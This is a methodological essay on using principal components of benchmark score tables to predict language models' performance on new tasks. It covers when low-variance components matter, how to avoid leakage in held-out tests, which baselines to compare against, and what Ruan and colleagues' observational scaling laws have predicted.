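The target is about 1.58 times benchmark 1 minus 0.95 times benchmark 2, in the original standardised scores. The negative weight on benchmark 2 is easy to miss in the raw data because the target correlates positively with both benchmarks, at 0.82 with benchmark 1 and 0.32 with benchmark 2. Benchmark 1 alone would explain 68% of the target's variance, almost twice as much as the first component does.

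With benchmarks this strongly correlated, a failure this large can occur only if the target gives one benchmark a positive weight and the other a negative weight. If neither weight is negative, the first component explains at least 90% of what the two benchmarks explain together. The second component explains more than the first only when the weights have opposite signs and the smaller is more than half the size of the larger, ignoring sign. By the same reasoning, in the table of eight benchmarks that all correlate at 0.75, the first component explains at least 78% of the predictable part of any target without negative weights.

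Negative weights can arise even though no one designs a task to penalise a skill. Suppose benchmark 1 sets hard reasoning problems as multiple choice and benchmark 2 sets easy ones in the same format, so that benchmark 2 mostly measures how well a model handles the format. If the new task asks for free-form answers, the best prediction subtracts some of the benchmark 2 score from the benchmark 1 score to remove the part due to format.

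When correlations are weaker, the first component can fail to predict a new task even if no weights are negative. This would happen for a task resembling A in the table that includes the copy of C.

The research group can check its fifteen results for signs that the target depends on the second component. When two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the share of the target's variance that the second component explains equals the squared difference between the target's correlations with the two benchmarks, divided by 0.4. That share is less than 1% if the correlations are 0.75 and 0.70, and about 64% if they are 0.82 and 0.32. A target that correlates much more strongly with one benchmark than with the other probably depends on something that the first component averages away. Correlations from fifteen models are imprecise, however, so only a large difference is informative.

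### Low-variance components that mattered

Statisticians argued over this problem long before anyone applied PCA to language models. By the late 1970s, several textbooks and papers had recommended keeping the components with large variances and dropping the rest. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called this a misconception and collected four counterexamples.

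| Subject | Predictors | Low-variance component that mattered | Share of the predictors' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | eighth | 0.06% |
| Onset date of the monsoon | 10 | tenth | under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | third | 0.4% |

In the monsoon data, which came from a 1980 study by Kung and Sharif, the first component accounted for 26% of the variance in the weather variables but explained 3% of the variance in onset dates. The eighth component explained 24% of the variance in onset dates, though it accounted for 3% of the variance in the weather variables.

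In the Cardiff example, the height of the cloud base depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum dominates the first component and their difference ends up in the last. In data from 1966 to 1973, the last component was by far the best predictor of cloud height. Like the invented target, cloud height rises with one of two strongly correlated measurements and falls with the other.

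Hadi and Ling (1998), cited alongside Jolliffe in Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007), showed that the last component can explain all of the variance in the target while the others explain none. In the two-benchmark table, this happens when the target is benchmark 1 minus benchmark 2. Each benchmark alone explains 10% of the variance in this target and both together explain all of it, but the first component explains none.

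Jolliffe's four examples were picked to make a point, so they cannot show how common such cases are, though he suspected they were "rather common in practice". In other data sets, the leading components predict well. Massy used 23 measures of income and education to predict household conditions in 1,090 districts of Chicago. The first two components explained 67% of the variance in refrigerator ownership, and all twenty that the computer could calculate explained 71%. In 1984, Berk used six data sets and reached the opposite conclusion to Jolliffe's. In several of them, all the predictors correlated strongly and positively with each other and with the target. Benchmark scores usually correlate in this way too, so Berk's cases may be a better guide to them than the Cardiff weather example.

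Benchmark scores are also noisy. Suppose independent noise accounts for 10% of the variance in each of the two standardised benchmarks. The noise then adds 0.1 to the variance in every direction, which is 6% of the first component's variance and half of the second's. A low-variance component can predict very well when the measurements are precise, as thermometer readings are, but a component with 0.4% of the variance in a benchmark table would probably be almost all noise.

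### Keeping too few components, or the wrong ones

In *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, van der Veen (2023) shows that dropping components from the regression raises its squared error by whatever those components would have explained. An analyst who drops an important component therefore overestimates how much of the target is random. The analyst can't tell from the eigenvalues how much explanatory power was lost, because that depends on how the dropped components relate to the target.

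Keeping a component can also make predictions worse. Each extra coefficient estimated from n results adds roughly 1/n of the unexplained variance to the expected error on new models. With fifteen results that is about 7%, so a component that would explain less than this is better left out, even if its effect is real. The estimated components may also be inaccurate when the table has few models for its number of benchmarks. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, derive formulas for the prediction error in large tables of this kind. The error depends on the eigenvalues, on how many components the analyst keeps and on the target's alignment with the components, which the analyst can't determine from the score table alone.

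Another option is to keep the components that correlate best with the target, whatever their variance. Massy described both this rule and selection by variance, and used correlation for the Chicago data, where there were 1,090 results to judge by. Choosing this way is risky with only fifteen results. If none of the twelve components were really related to the target, there would still be about an even chance that at least one had a correlation with it above 0.5 in either direction, and so appeared to explain over a quarter of its variance. In his lecture, Cook recalls a similar concern from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who studied the effect of weather on wheat yields in 1924. Fisher had few years of harvests and many possible weather variables, and insisted on choosing the variables without looking at the harvest figures. PCA meets this requirement because it never uses the target. Methods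 such as partial least squares use the target to choose directions, so they need enough results to do it safely.

Selecting components individually also fails when the predictive information is spread thinly across many of them. Cook points out that a target might depend on only a few of the original predictors but depend slightly on many components. A regression on the benchmarks themselves would then be simpler than one on any subset of components.

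More benchmarks do not necessarily improve prediction. Artigue and Smith (2018) argue that the failings of principal component regression get worse when there are many candidate predictors, which is when people usually consider the method most useful. For example, adding the copy of C made the first component a worse predictor of any target resembling A.

### Why PCA's order is right on average

Cook traces the main disagreement to the statistician David Cox and to Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey. Cox wrote in 1968 that there was "no logical reason" why the target should not be closely tied to the least important component. Mosteller and Tukey agreed in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such a target, but doubted that such targets arise in nature.

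We can make their intuition precise with the second version of the contribution formula. Suppose we know nothing about the target's weights on the benchmarks, so that β is equally likely to point in any direction and has a fixed length, which we set to 1. With p benchmarks, (βᵀwⱼ)² then averages 1/p for every component. The expected amount of target variance that component j explains is therefore λⱼ/p, which is proportional to its eigenvalue. For two benchmarks with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, the expected amounts are 0.9 and 0.1.

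These figures are amounts of variance, and the average share is less lopsided. Averaged across all directions, the first component explains 75% of the target's variance. A target that depends mostly on the second component varies little in total, so a small amount of variance can be most of that target's variance.

In *Comment*, a response to Cook's lecture, Li (2007) conjectured that if the covariance matrix and the target's weights are drawn independently and at random, the first component is more likely than any other to have the strongest correlation with the target. In simulations with two predictors, the first component had the stronger correlation 65% of the time under one way of drawing the matrix and 73.5% under another. Li called the tendency modest and expected it to stay modest with more predictors. In *On Principal Components and Regression*, Artemiou and Li (2009) proved the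 weaker result that, for any two components, the one with the larger eigenvalue has a better than even chance of correlating more strongly with the target.

Ni (2011), in *Principal Component Regression Revisited*, found the exact probability. As Jones and Artemiou (2020), in *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors*, state the result, when all directions of β are equally likely, component i beats a lower-ranked component j with probability

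(2/π) × arctan √(λᵢ/λⱼ).

For eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, the square root of their ratio is 3, and the first component explains more of the target than the second with probability 0.80. For Li's first simulation, the formula gives 0.64, close to the simulated 65%. Li drew both eigenvalues from the same range, whereas benchmark tables usually have one dominant eigenvalue. In the table of eight benchmarks that correlate at 0.75, the first component explains more of the target than any given later one with probability 0.87.

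Artemiou and Li (2013) extended the result to single-index models, in which the target depends on a weighted sum of the predictors passed through a curve. Ruan and colleagues' S-shaped formula has this form. The extension needs a further condition on the predictors' distribution. This condition holds when the cloud of points is elliptical, but may fail for a table that mixes a few strong models with many weak ones.

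Another defence is that keeping the leading components limits the worst-case error. According to Jones and Artemiou, Hall and Yang (2010) showed in *Ordering and selecting components in multivariate or functional data linear prediction* that this choice minimises the largest possible error when the analyst has no information about the target. In the example, if β has unit length, dropping the second component loses at most 0.2 units of target variance, while dropping the first can lose 1.8. Keeping the first is therefore safer, but if those 0.2 units are all of the target's variance, the first component cannot predict the target at all.

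All these arguments depend on what we assume about a target we know nothing about. If its weights on the benchmarks are equally likely to point in any direction, components with larger eigenvalues explain more of its variance on average. If its weights on the standardised components are equally likely to point in any direction, each of the two components explains half of its variance on average, whatever the eigenvalues are. We cannot tell from the score table which assumption is right.

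For benchmark scores, the first assumption seems more reasonable and may even be too pessimistic. In the one case in five where the second component predicts better, the target always has a positive weight on one benchmark and a negative weight on the other. If the skills that existing benchmarks test improve performance on most new tasks, such targets should be rarer than one in five. This argument is less reassuring for a developer choosing between two models with similar overall ability, because the models differ in the later components.

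Cook also warns, in a rejoinder, against reading too much into a high correlation. Suppose the target equals benchmark 1 in the two-benchmark table. The first component explains 0.9 units of the target's variance and leaves 0.1 unexplained, so it explains 90%. Now suppose we add many old, weak models, which raise the first eigenvalue from 1.8 to 18, measured in the same units, and leave the second at 0.2. The first component then explains 9 units and still leaves 0.1 unexplained, so the share rises to 99%, but the prediction for any particular model is no more accurate.

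### What a new task must share with the old benchmarks

Ideally, a capability vector would retain everything in the original scores that helps predict a new task. Adragni and Cook (2009), in *Sufficient dimension reduction and prediction in regression*, call a reduction sufficient if the original predictors add no information about the target once the reduction is known. They note that principal components are computed from the predictors alone, so they are not guaranteed to be sufficient. The same three numbers per model may therefore be sufficient for predicting one task and nearly useless for another.

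A capability vector can predict a new task only if the task draws on directions along which models' scores on the old benchmarks vary, and the analyst has kept those directions. Either condition can fail on its own. Suppose the kept components explain 50% of the variance in scores on the new task, the dropped ones would explain another 10%, and the remaining 40% comes from an ability uncorrelated with every benchmark in the table, such as keeping track of a plan over several hours. Restoring the dropped components raises the share explained to 60%. No linear formula using the same scores can raise it further, because every weighted sum of the benchmarks is uncorrelated with the missing ability. To explain more, the analyst would have to add a benchmark that measures that ability.

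An analyst can help tell the two failures apart by fitting one regression on a few components and another on all the benchmarks, then comparing their predictions on withheld results. If the full regression predicts much better, the dropped components contained useful information. If both predict badly, the benchmarks may not measure an ability the new task requires, though noise in the new task's scores or too few results would have the same effect.

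A benchmark can test the ability a new task requires and still not help predict performance on that task if all the models in the table score the same on it. For example, if every model scores zero on a test of long computer jobs, that column has no variance and cannot influence any component. The first model able to do such jobs would outperform the older models on the new task, but nobody could have estimated the right weight for that test from the older models' scores.

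A capability vector can often partly predict an ability that no benchmark measures, because larger models tend to be better at most things. But it can predict only the part of that ability that rises with general performance, and only if the correlation holds for new models. If a developer trains a model specifically to follow long plans, the model's general scores may barely change, and the prediction of its planning ability will then be too low.

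## Setting up a test on tasks the method has not seen

Testing whether a capability vector predicts a new task requires withheld results, which the analyst should choose before comparing methods. Suppose the analyst tries twenty equally good combinations of scaling, imputation and number of components, and their measured errors on the withheld tasks differ only by independent chance, with a standard error of half a point. The combination that does best will look almost a full point better than it is, on average. To avoid this, the analyst can compare methods on one group of tasks and then measure the winner's error, once, on another.

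A test is safer still if someone else holds the answers. In one competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, entrants submit a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer each question of a benchmark correctly, and the organisers keep the benchmarks hidden. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) describe their entry in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*. Researchers working alone can instead publish their predictions before the results exist.

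### Three claims that need different tests

"The method predicts new results" can mean that it predicts a new model's scores on known tasks, a known model's score on a new task, or a stronger model's score on a new task. In each case, every step of the test may use only data that would be available when making a real prediction.

| Claim | What to withhold | Scaling, imputation and components may use | The regression may use |
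|---|---|---|---|
| New model, known tasks | The model's row, apart from the few scores it would already have | Every other model's scores on every task | Other models' results on the tasks to be predicted |
| Known model, new task | The task's column | Every model's scores on the old benchmarks | The few results that exist for the new task |
| Stronger model, new task | The task's column and the strongest models' rows | Weaker models' scores on the old benchmarks | Weaker models' results on the new task |

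Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well a method could predict new models' scores on known tasks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. For each of 27 newer models, they fitted a two-factor method to earlier releases only, revealed some of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 4.8 points with five scores revealed and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because each revealed score counts as an error of zero. If a model has 25 known scores and the method sees ten of them, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 errors on the scores it had to predict.

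*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error below 7 points on 112 withheld tasks after a model has answered only 16 questions. But the tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The method had already learned from the other 55 models' answers to all the questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would predict scores on a newly written task.

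The research group with fifteen results is predicting how known models will score on a new task. It can therefore use all fifty-five rows to scale the scores, impute missing ones and compute the components, but it has only fifteen results for fitting the regression. The group can test this procedure by treating each of its twelve benchmarks in turn as the new task and recomputing the capability vectors from the other eleven.

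The rehearsal should also fit the regression to only fifteen results. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicts four benchmarks from 13 or 14 others. Its average errors range from 0.11 to 0.21 with one training model and from 0.04 to 0.10 with the largest number available, but they hardly change beyond 64 models. A test with 64 training models would therefore underestimate the error the group should expect with fifteen.

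If some of the other forty models are stronger than all fifteen, the group is making the third claim, and leaving out models at random does not test it. For models that don't exist yet, the group must also fix the means, standard deviations and component weights in advance. Fixed scaling can be badly off when it is based on few scores. In an experiment in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), one task had only two training scores, and a withheld model's score was 15 standard deviations above their mean.

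### How the answers leak into the test

Data leakage occurs when information about the withheld results reaches the method before the test. The simplest case is leaving the target in the score table. Suppose the target is random noise, uncorrelated with two benchmarks that correlate with each other at 0.8. If the analyst includes the target as a third standardised column, the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1 and 0.2, and the second component is the target itself. A capability vector made of the first two components will then appear to predict the noise perfectly.

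Imputation can cause the same problem less visibly. If the analyst fills in missing benchmark scores before removing the target column, the filled-in values still carry information about the target after the column is gone.

Near-copies of a withheld model or benchmark also leak information about its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged different settings of one model, and different versions of one benchmark, because the scores of one could otherwise be predicted almost directly from those of the other. They also predicted each benchmark again after removing every other benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. This clearly changed the errors, while removing all benchmarks on the same subject had no detectable effect. Analysts should therefore check correlations as well as titles for near-copies. If the real target may be unlike anything in the table, it makes sense to report the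 error both with and without the benchmarks most similar to each withheld task.

A language model used as the predictor may have memorised the scores it is asked to predict. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict withheld scores from those of five similar models, its median error was 3.5 points with the real names and 4.7 with the names hidden. Some of that advantage may come from legitimate background knowledge and some from memorised published results. Shan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight benchmarks released after its training data ended. It ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than ranking them by release date did, a difference that could be due to chance.

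### Baselines that a capability vector should beat

| Baseline | What it suggests if the vector does no better |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the standardised scores | The components' weights add nothing |
| Best single benchmark | Combining benchmarks adds nothing |
| Ridge regression on all benchmarks | Compressing the scores adds nothing |
| Model size | The vector may be a roundabout measure of size |
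| Release date | The vector may only separate old models from new ones |

The first component is often close to an average of the benchmark scores, so if a capability vector predicts no better than that average, its later components add nothing. The analyst must choose the best single benchmark using only the training results. With twelve candidates and fifteen results, the benchmark that predicts best will do so partly by chance.

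Luck can also make a single benchmark look better than a combined score when few models are compared. According to a reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an Epoch AI paper, a combined capability score explained 75% of the variance in the length of tasks that models could complete, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Some single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but none of those shared more than 13 models with the task-length data.

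Ridge regression is usually the hardest of the five to beat. It fits a weight to every benchmark but keeps the weights small by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. When the regression is written in terms of principal components, the penalty multiplies each ordinary regression coefficient by λ/(λ + k), where λ is the component's eigenvalue and k sets the strength of the penalty. With eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2 and k = 0.2, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5. Principal component regression with one component uses factors of 1 and 0. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the coefficients of low-variance components more without discarding them, so a useful later component can still contribute.

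Simpler methods can predict better than more complicated ones. *SimBA* (2025), which predicts a model's remaining scores from a few representative datasets, found that small neural networks consistently did worse than ridge regression and nearest-neighbour regression.

A model's size and release date can be used to predict its performance without any benchmark scores. Size is often unpublished. Only 25 of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models had a published parameter count. Release dates are easier to find and also informative. In Shan and colleagues' data, ranking systems from newest to oldest put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On the eight newest benchmarks, release date alone explained 35% of the variance between systems. In a separate comparison, using scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs of recent systems in the right order.

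Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlations that capability vectors rely on. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI sees this as support for a single capability score, but warns that benchmarks covering long periods tend to correlate more, because older and newer models differ on almost any task.

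Time Horizons, the evaluator METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it can more easily disagree with other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* describes a related problem. An attempt to group benchmarks by content instead grouped them by release period, because benchmarks from the same period had been tried on the same models.

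A random split of models from 2019 to 2025 mixes easy comparisons between models released years apart with harder ones between models of similar age, so the analyst should repeat the test on models released within, say, a year of each other. If the capability vector no longer predicts better than release date in that group, its earlier advantage came mostly from differences between model generations.

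### Counting tasks instead of models

The sample size for a claim about new tasks is the number of withheld tasks. Data from thousands of models can show very precisely that method A beats method B on one task, but not whether A will also beat B on another task.

Suppose the difference between the two methods' errors has a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks. With nineteen tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 2/√19, or 0.46 points, however many models there are. Detecting an average advantage of half a point at two standard errors would take 64 tasks. The tasks should also be reasonably independent, since nineteen puzzles from one collection in one format provide less evidence than nineteen unrelated tasks.

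Methods A and B should be compared task by task, because some tasks are hard for every method to predict, and subtracting B's error from A's on the same task removes that shared difficulty. The simplest check is a sign test, which counts each method's wins and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a count at least as lopsided. With 19 withheld tasks, as in Kearns's comparison, a method must win on at least 15 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

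In Shan and colleagues' trial, starting the program from Claude's estimate of each system's accuracy lowered the error in 33 of 39 cases, compared with guessing 50% for every question. This is weaker evidence than 39 independent cases would give, because the cases came from only seven benchmarks. The estimate helped on six of them. If it were equally likely to help or hurt on each benchmark, it would help on at least six of the seven one time in 16.

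A test can also include fewer independent models than its total suggests. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's 4,395 models, are adaptations of a few base models. If prediction errors within a family correlate at 0.8, fifteen models from five families of three provide about as much information as six independent models.

*CogBattery* (2026) withholds one model family at a time from a table of 54 models in 23 families and 13 tasks. To predict each task, it computes the scaling and the first component of the other twelve tasks from the remaining families only. It gives each family equal weight in the error and resamples whole families to estimate the uncertainty.

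### Testing on stronger models

Withholding families may still leave the test too easy. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found that most prediction methods do much worse on models stronger than those used for fitting. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using each method to predict a model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. In one test they split the models at random, and in the other they fitted the methods on the weakest half and tested them on the strongest 30%.

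| Method | Average error, random split (points) | Average error, stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on those answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| PCA | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Regression with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On models similar to the training models, PCA beat the plain average of 50 answers. On stronger models, its error was three times that of the plain average. Even with 200 questions, PCA's error was 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. This is probably partly because these methods learn which questions weak models get right together, and that pattern changes as models improve. Ridge regression also pulls its estimates towards the training models' average score, which is too low for a stronger model.

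The method that still worked fits a regression to the strong new model's own answers and corrects the estimate by the regression's average error on the 50 questions. It can make this correction only because the model has already attempted part of the task. This suggests that even a few runs of the research group's new test on the strongest models would be worth the expense.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the experiment on seven benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions. When they fitted their best method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on stronger ones, its average error rose from 1.5 points to 10.5, while the error from a plain random sample rose from 2.8 to 3.1. Fitting on the weakest 70% still gave an error of 7.6. Withholding a whole model family left the error at about 1.5. Zeng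 and Papailiopoulos similarly found that removing models from the same provider had no clear effect on the errors, but removing models with very similar scores did.

Both experiments on stronger models predict a benchmark score from individual answers on that same benchmark, using PCA or regression, and neither uses a capability vector. They therefore test prediction for a stronger model on a known task. I would not expect prediction to be easier on a new task.

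The share of variance explained across all models can hide this failure, because including many weak models raises it without making predictions for strong ones more accurate. The results should therefore include a separate error for the strongest models, in points, next to the errors of the baselines.

### A checklist

1. Write down which of the three claims the test is for.
2. Fix the withheld tasks, the error measure and the baselines before comparing methods.
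3. Remove the target column, and any near-copies, before scaling or imputation.
4. Give the regression only as many results as it will have in practice.
5. Make every choice, including the number of components, without the withheld results.
6. Compare methods task by task, and report the number of tasks.
7. Keep each model family on one side of the split.
8. Test on models stronger than any used for fitting, and report their error separately.

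## What PCA capability vectors have predicted so far

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which use PCA capability vectors to forecast model performance. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute. Each model family needs its own law because families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, but most families have only three to five models to fit it to. Observational scaling laws instead pool the public benchmark scores of many families.

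### Three equations

Let S be a model's capability vector, Bᵢ its score on benchmark i minus the benchmark's mean, C its training computation, and Y its score on the target task. The method assumes the following.

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bᵢ ≈ γᵢᵀS | Every benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few capabilities |
| S ≈ θ log C + ν | Within a family, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation; θ and ν differ between families |
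| logit(Y) ≈ βᵀS + α | The target depends only on the capabilities; β and α are the same for all families |

PCA supplies the weights γ and the vectors S. The third equation gives the forecasts. It makes the strong assumption that two models with the same capability vector do equally well on the new task, even if they come from different families. Substituting the second equation into the third gives an S-shaped curve in log C for each family, which is the usual form of a scaling law for benchmark scores.

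The score table covered eight benchmarks and 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues used PCA imputation to fill in the missing scores, which made up less than 1% of the table. They subtracted each benchmark's mean but did not scale the scores to equal variance. Scores range from 27% to 89% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only from 32% to 60% on TruthfulQA. The shares of variance explained, nearly 80% for one component and 97% for three, therefore depend partly on these spreads.

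To predict a target, they fit β and α by least squares to the models with known results. They let the curve level off at a floor of up to 20%, to allow for tasks where guessing earns marks, but the floor was zero in most of their fits.

### Weaker models for fitting, stronger ones for testing

Ruan and colleagues fitted the imputation, the components and the regression to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations), then tested the predictions on the 30 models trained with more. The largest of these, Llama 3 70B, used 75 times as much computation as Llama 2 7B. This split tests whether the method can predict a stronger model's score on a new task.

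On most tasks, capability vectors predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training computation did, and model size did worse still. The table of models shows why. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, used 17 times as much computation as Microsoft's Phi-2 but scored 31% on MMLU, against Phi-2's 58%. (This somewhat overstates Phi-2's efficiency, because its figure leaves out the computation used to generate its synthetic training text.) No single curve in log C can fit both models, but a curve in S can, because S already reflects how well each model performs. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, where computation also predicted performance reasonably well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over its many subtasks removes much of the noise.

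The split is less demanding than it sounds because it sorts models by computation. BLOOM counts as one of the "stronger" models, although several models in the weaker group are better. Models like BLOOM are easy to predict from benchmark scores and hard to predict from computation alone, which widens the gap between the two methods. Ruan and colleagues also split the models by their accuracy on the target. Three components had a lower overall error than computation in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered four tasks and both ways of splitting, with the dividing line at many different places.

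Computation is also a weak baseline. Averaging the eight benchmark scores, or fitting a ridge regression to all of them, would have used the same information as the capability vector, whereas Ruan and colleagues' main baselines were computation and model size. Their results show that benchmark scores predict new tasks better than computation does, but provide less evidence about whether PCA is a good way to combine the scores.

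### "Emergent" tasks and chain-of-thought prompting

Some tasks are called emergent because small models score near zero on them and larger ones suddenly do well. Ruan and colleagues tested four from BIG-bench: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With the usual cutoff between weaker and stronger models, many of the weaker ones were already nearly perfect at the arithmetic, so for those two tasks the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and dropped the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the score table.

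They also tested whether the method could predict how much two techniques would help. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency samples several such answers (five here) and takes the most common one. They fitted a separate curve to GSM8K scores for each technique and another to scores with neither, again leaving GSM8K out of the score table.

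To make the curves comparable, they converted each model's predicted performance into the computation that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. The published formulas give the following predictions for models equivalent to Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, which used ten times as much computation as the 7B model.

| Task | Equivalent to Llama 2 7B | Equivalent to Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 84% | over 99% |
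| Two-digit multiplication | 46% | 89% |
| Unscrambling words | 9% | 44% |
| Persian questions | 2% | 16% |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6% | 17% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought and self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds 11 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger one, while self-consistency adds little to either. The curves were fitted to models no larger than Llama 2 7B, for which the gain from chain-of-thought prompting is modest, but they correctly predicted that the gain would grow in larger models.

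The word and Persian tasks are the more impressive of the "emergent" ones, because the method had to predict a rise from models that mostly scored very low. The uncertainty is wide, particularly for Persian, because so few results were above chance. On another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the predicted curve did not closely match the actual one. Ruan and colleagues think their benchmarks may not cover the ability this task needs.

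The fitted weights for subtraction are strange. The formula is

logit(Y) = 5.98 × PC1 + 8.74 × PC2 + 39.55 × PC3 − 4.68.

A component's contribution to the prediction is its variance times its squared coefficient. The third coefficient is 6.6 times the first, so the third component contributes more than the first if its variance is more than about one forty-fourth as large. This is the situation Jolliffe warned about. But when we convert the formula back into benchmark weights, the largest, 34.27, belongs to XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to in several languages. Winogrande, a similar test in English, has a weight of −7.96. Understanding pronouns has no obvious connection to subtraction, so the XWinograd weight probably reflects something else about how the models were trained. Such a large weight also makes the formula fragile. If a model's XWinograd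 score is one percentage point too high by luck, its subtraction forecast will be up to 8 points too high.

### Predictions published in advance

When Ruan and colleagues released the paper in May 2024, they published the fitted formulas with all parameter values. In September they tested the formulas on 20 models from eight families released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the "emergent" tasks held up well. The predictions for direct answers on GSM8K were somewhat off but followed the trend, and were again better than predictions from training compute.

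Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments, so the withheld results in the original tests influenced the method. Results from the later models could not have influenced it, because the formulas had already been published.

For the strongest new models, though, subtraction was an easy test of the forecasts. Under the published formula, any model at least equivalent to Llama 2 13B should score 95% or more on it, so the forecast for Llama 3.1 405B was a nearly perfect score. That model's scores on unscrambling and Persian questions were better tests of the forecasts.

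The advance predictions were also for new models on tasks that the formulas already covered. Estimating β and α for a new task still requires results from a fair number of weaker models. Across all their experiments, Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on about 13 tasks, six of which are arithmetic or mathematics. That is enough tasks to show that the approach can work, but too few to estimate how often it will fail on a different kind of task.

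### GPT-4 as an agent

The result closest to the research group's problem concerns AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model must take actions over many steps. Ruan and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, including commercial ones, and computed new components for them. They could not compare the results with predictions from training computation, because developers do not publish that figure for the commercial models.

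They withheld only the top tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the withheld models scored more than 10 points above the rest. But so few predictions could be close by luck, and GPT-4 was the best model on nearly everything at the time, so any measure of general ability would have ranked it first. When they withheld the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the strongest models.

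HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has the largest fitted weight in both formulas, 2.63 for AgentBench and 3.36 for AgentBoard. In the AgentBench formula, GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B Chat on HumanEval (87% against 32%) adds 1.46 to its predicted logit, and its lead on MMLU (86% against 63%) adds 0.54.

Among the base models, the low-variance third component mainly adds information about programming. An analyst who kept only one component would have lost much of this information. Consistent with this, Ruan and colleagues found that agent predictions were best with two or three components. In the AgentBench formula, the third component has a larger coefficient than the first in absolute value (2.82 against 2.32), although its low variance limits how much it can change the predictions.

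### Which models to run the new test on

If a new task needs results from weaker models, the research group should think about which models to pay for. Ruan and colleagues borrow a criterion from the theory of experimental design called V-optimality. Let S now be the table of capability vectors for all the models, and S_M the same table for a chosen subset M. In a linear regression, the expected prediction error is proportional to

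Tr(Sᵀ S (S_Mᵀ S_M)⁻¹),

where Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The best subset makes this as small as possible. It depends only on the capability vectors, so the group can choose its models before running the new test on any of them.

Suppose we can test only two of the five models in the invented table and want to estimate one coefficient for each of the two components. Models A and E, the weakest and the strongest on benchmark 1, are a poor choice because their capability vectors, (−1.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), are exact opposites. Their results cannot separate the effect of the first component from that of the second, so the criterion is infinite. Model B is as weak overall as A but has a different profile, with the vector (−1.5, 0.5). Replacing A with B lowers the criterion to 4, compared with 2 for testing all five models.

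Ruan and colleagues searched all combinations of whole model families. In the GSM8K experiments, 12 well-chosen models predicted about as well as all 47, while random sets of similar size did much worse. Their recommended 12 mix Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with the relatively weak Falcon family and DeepSeek-Coder, which specialises in programming. These models are now out of date, but the fifteen models should still differ in what they are good at as well as in how good they are.

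### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

In all these tests, the formula used the stronger model's actual benchmark scores. It can predict how a model will do on an expensive test once someone has run the cheap ones. Predicting how next year's models will do also requires forecasting their capability vectors.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores from the first principal component alone. They also made predictions from Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. When predicting a benchmark, they left it out of the PCA.

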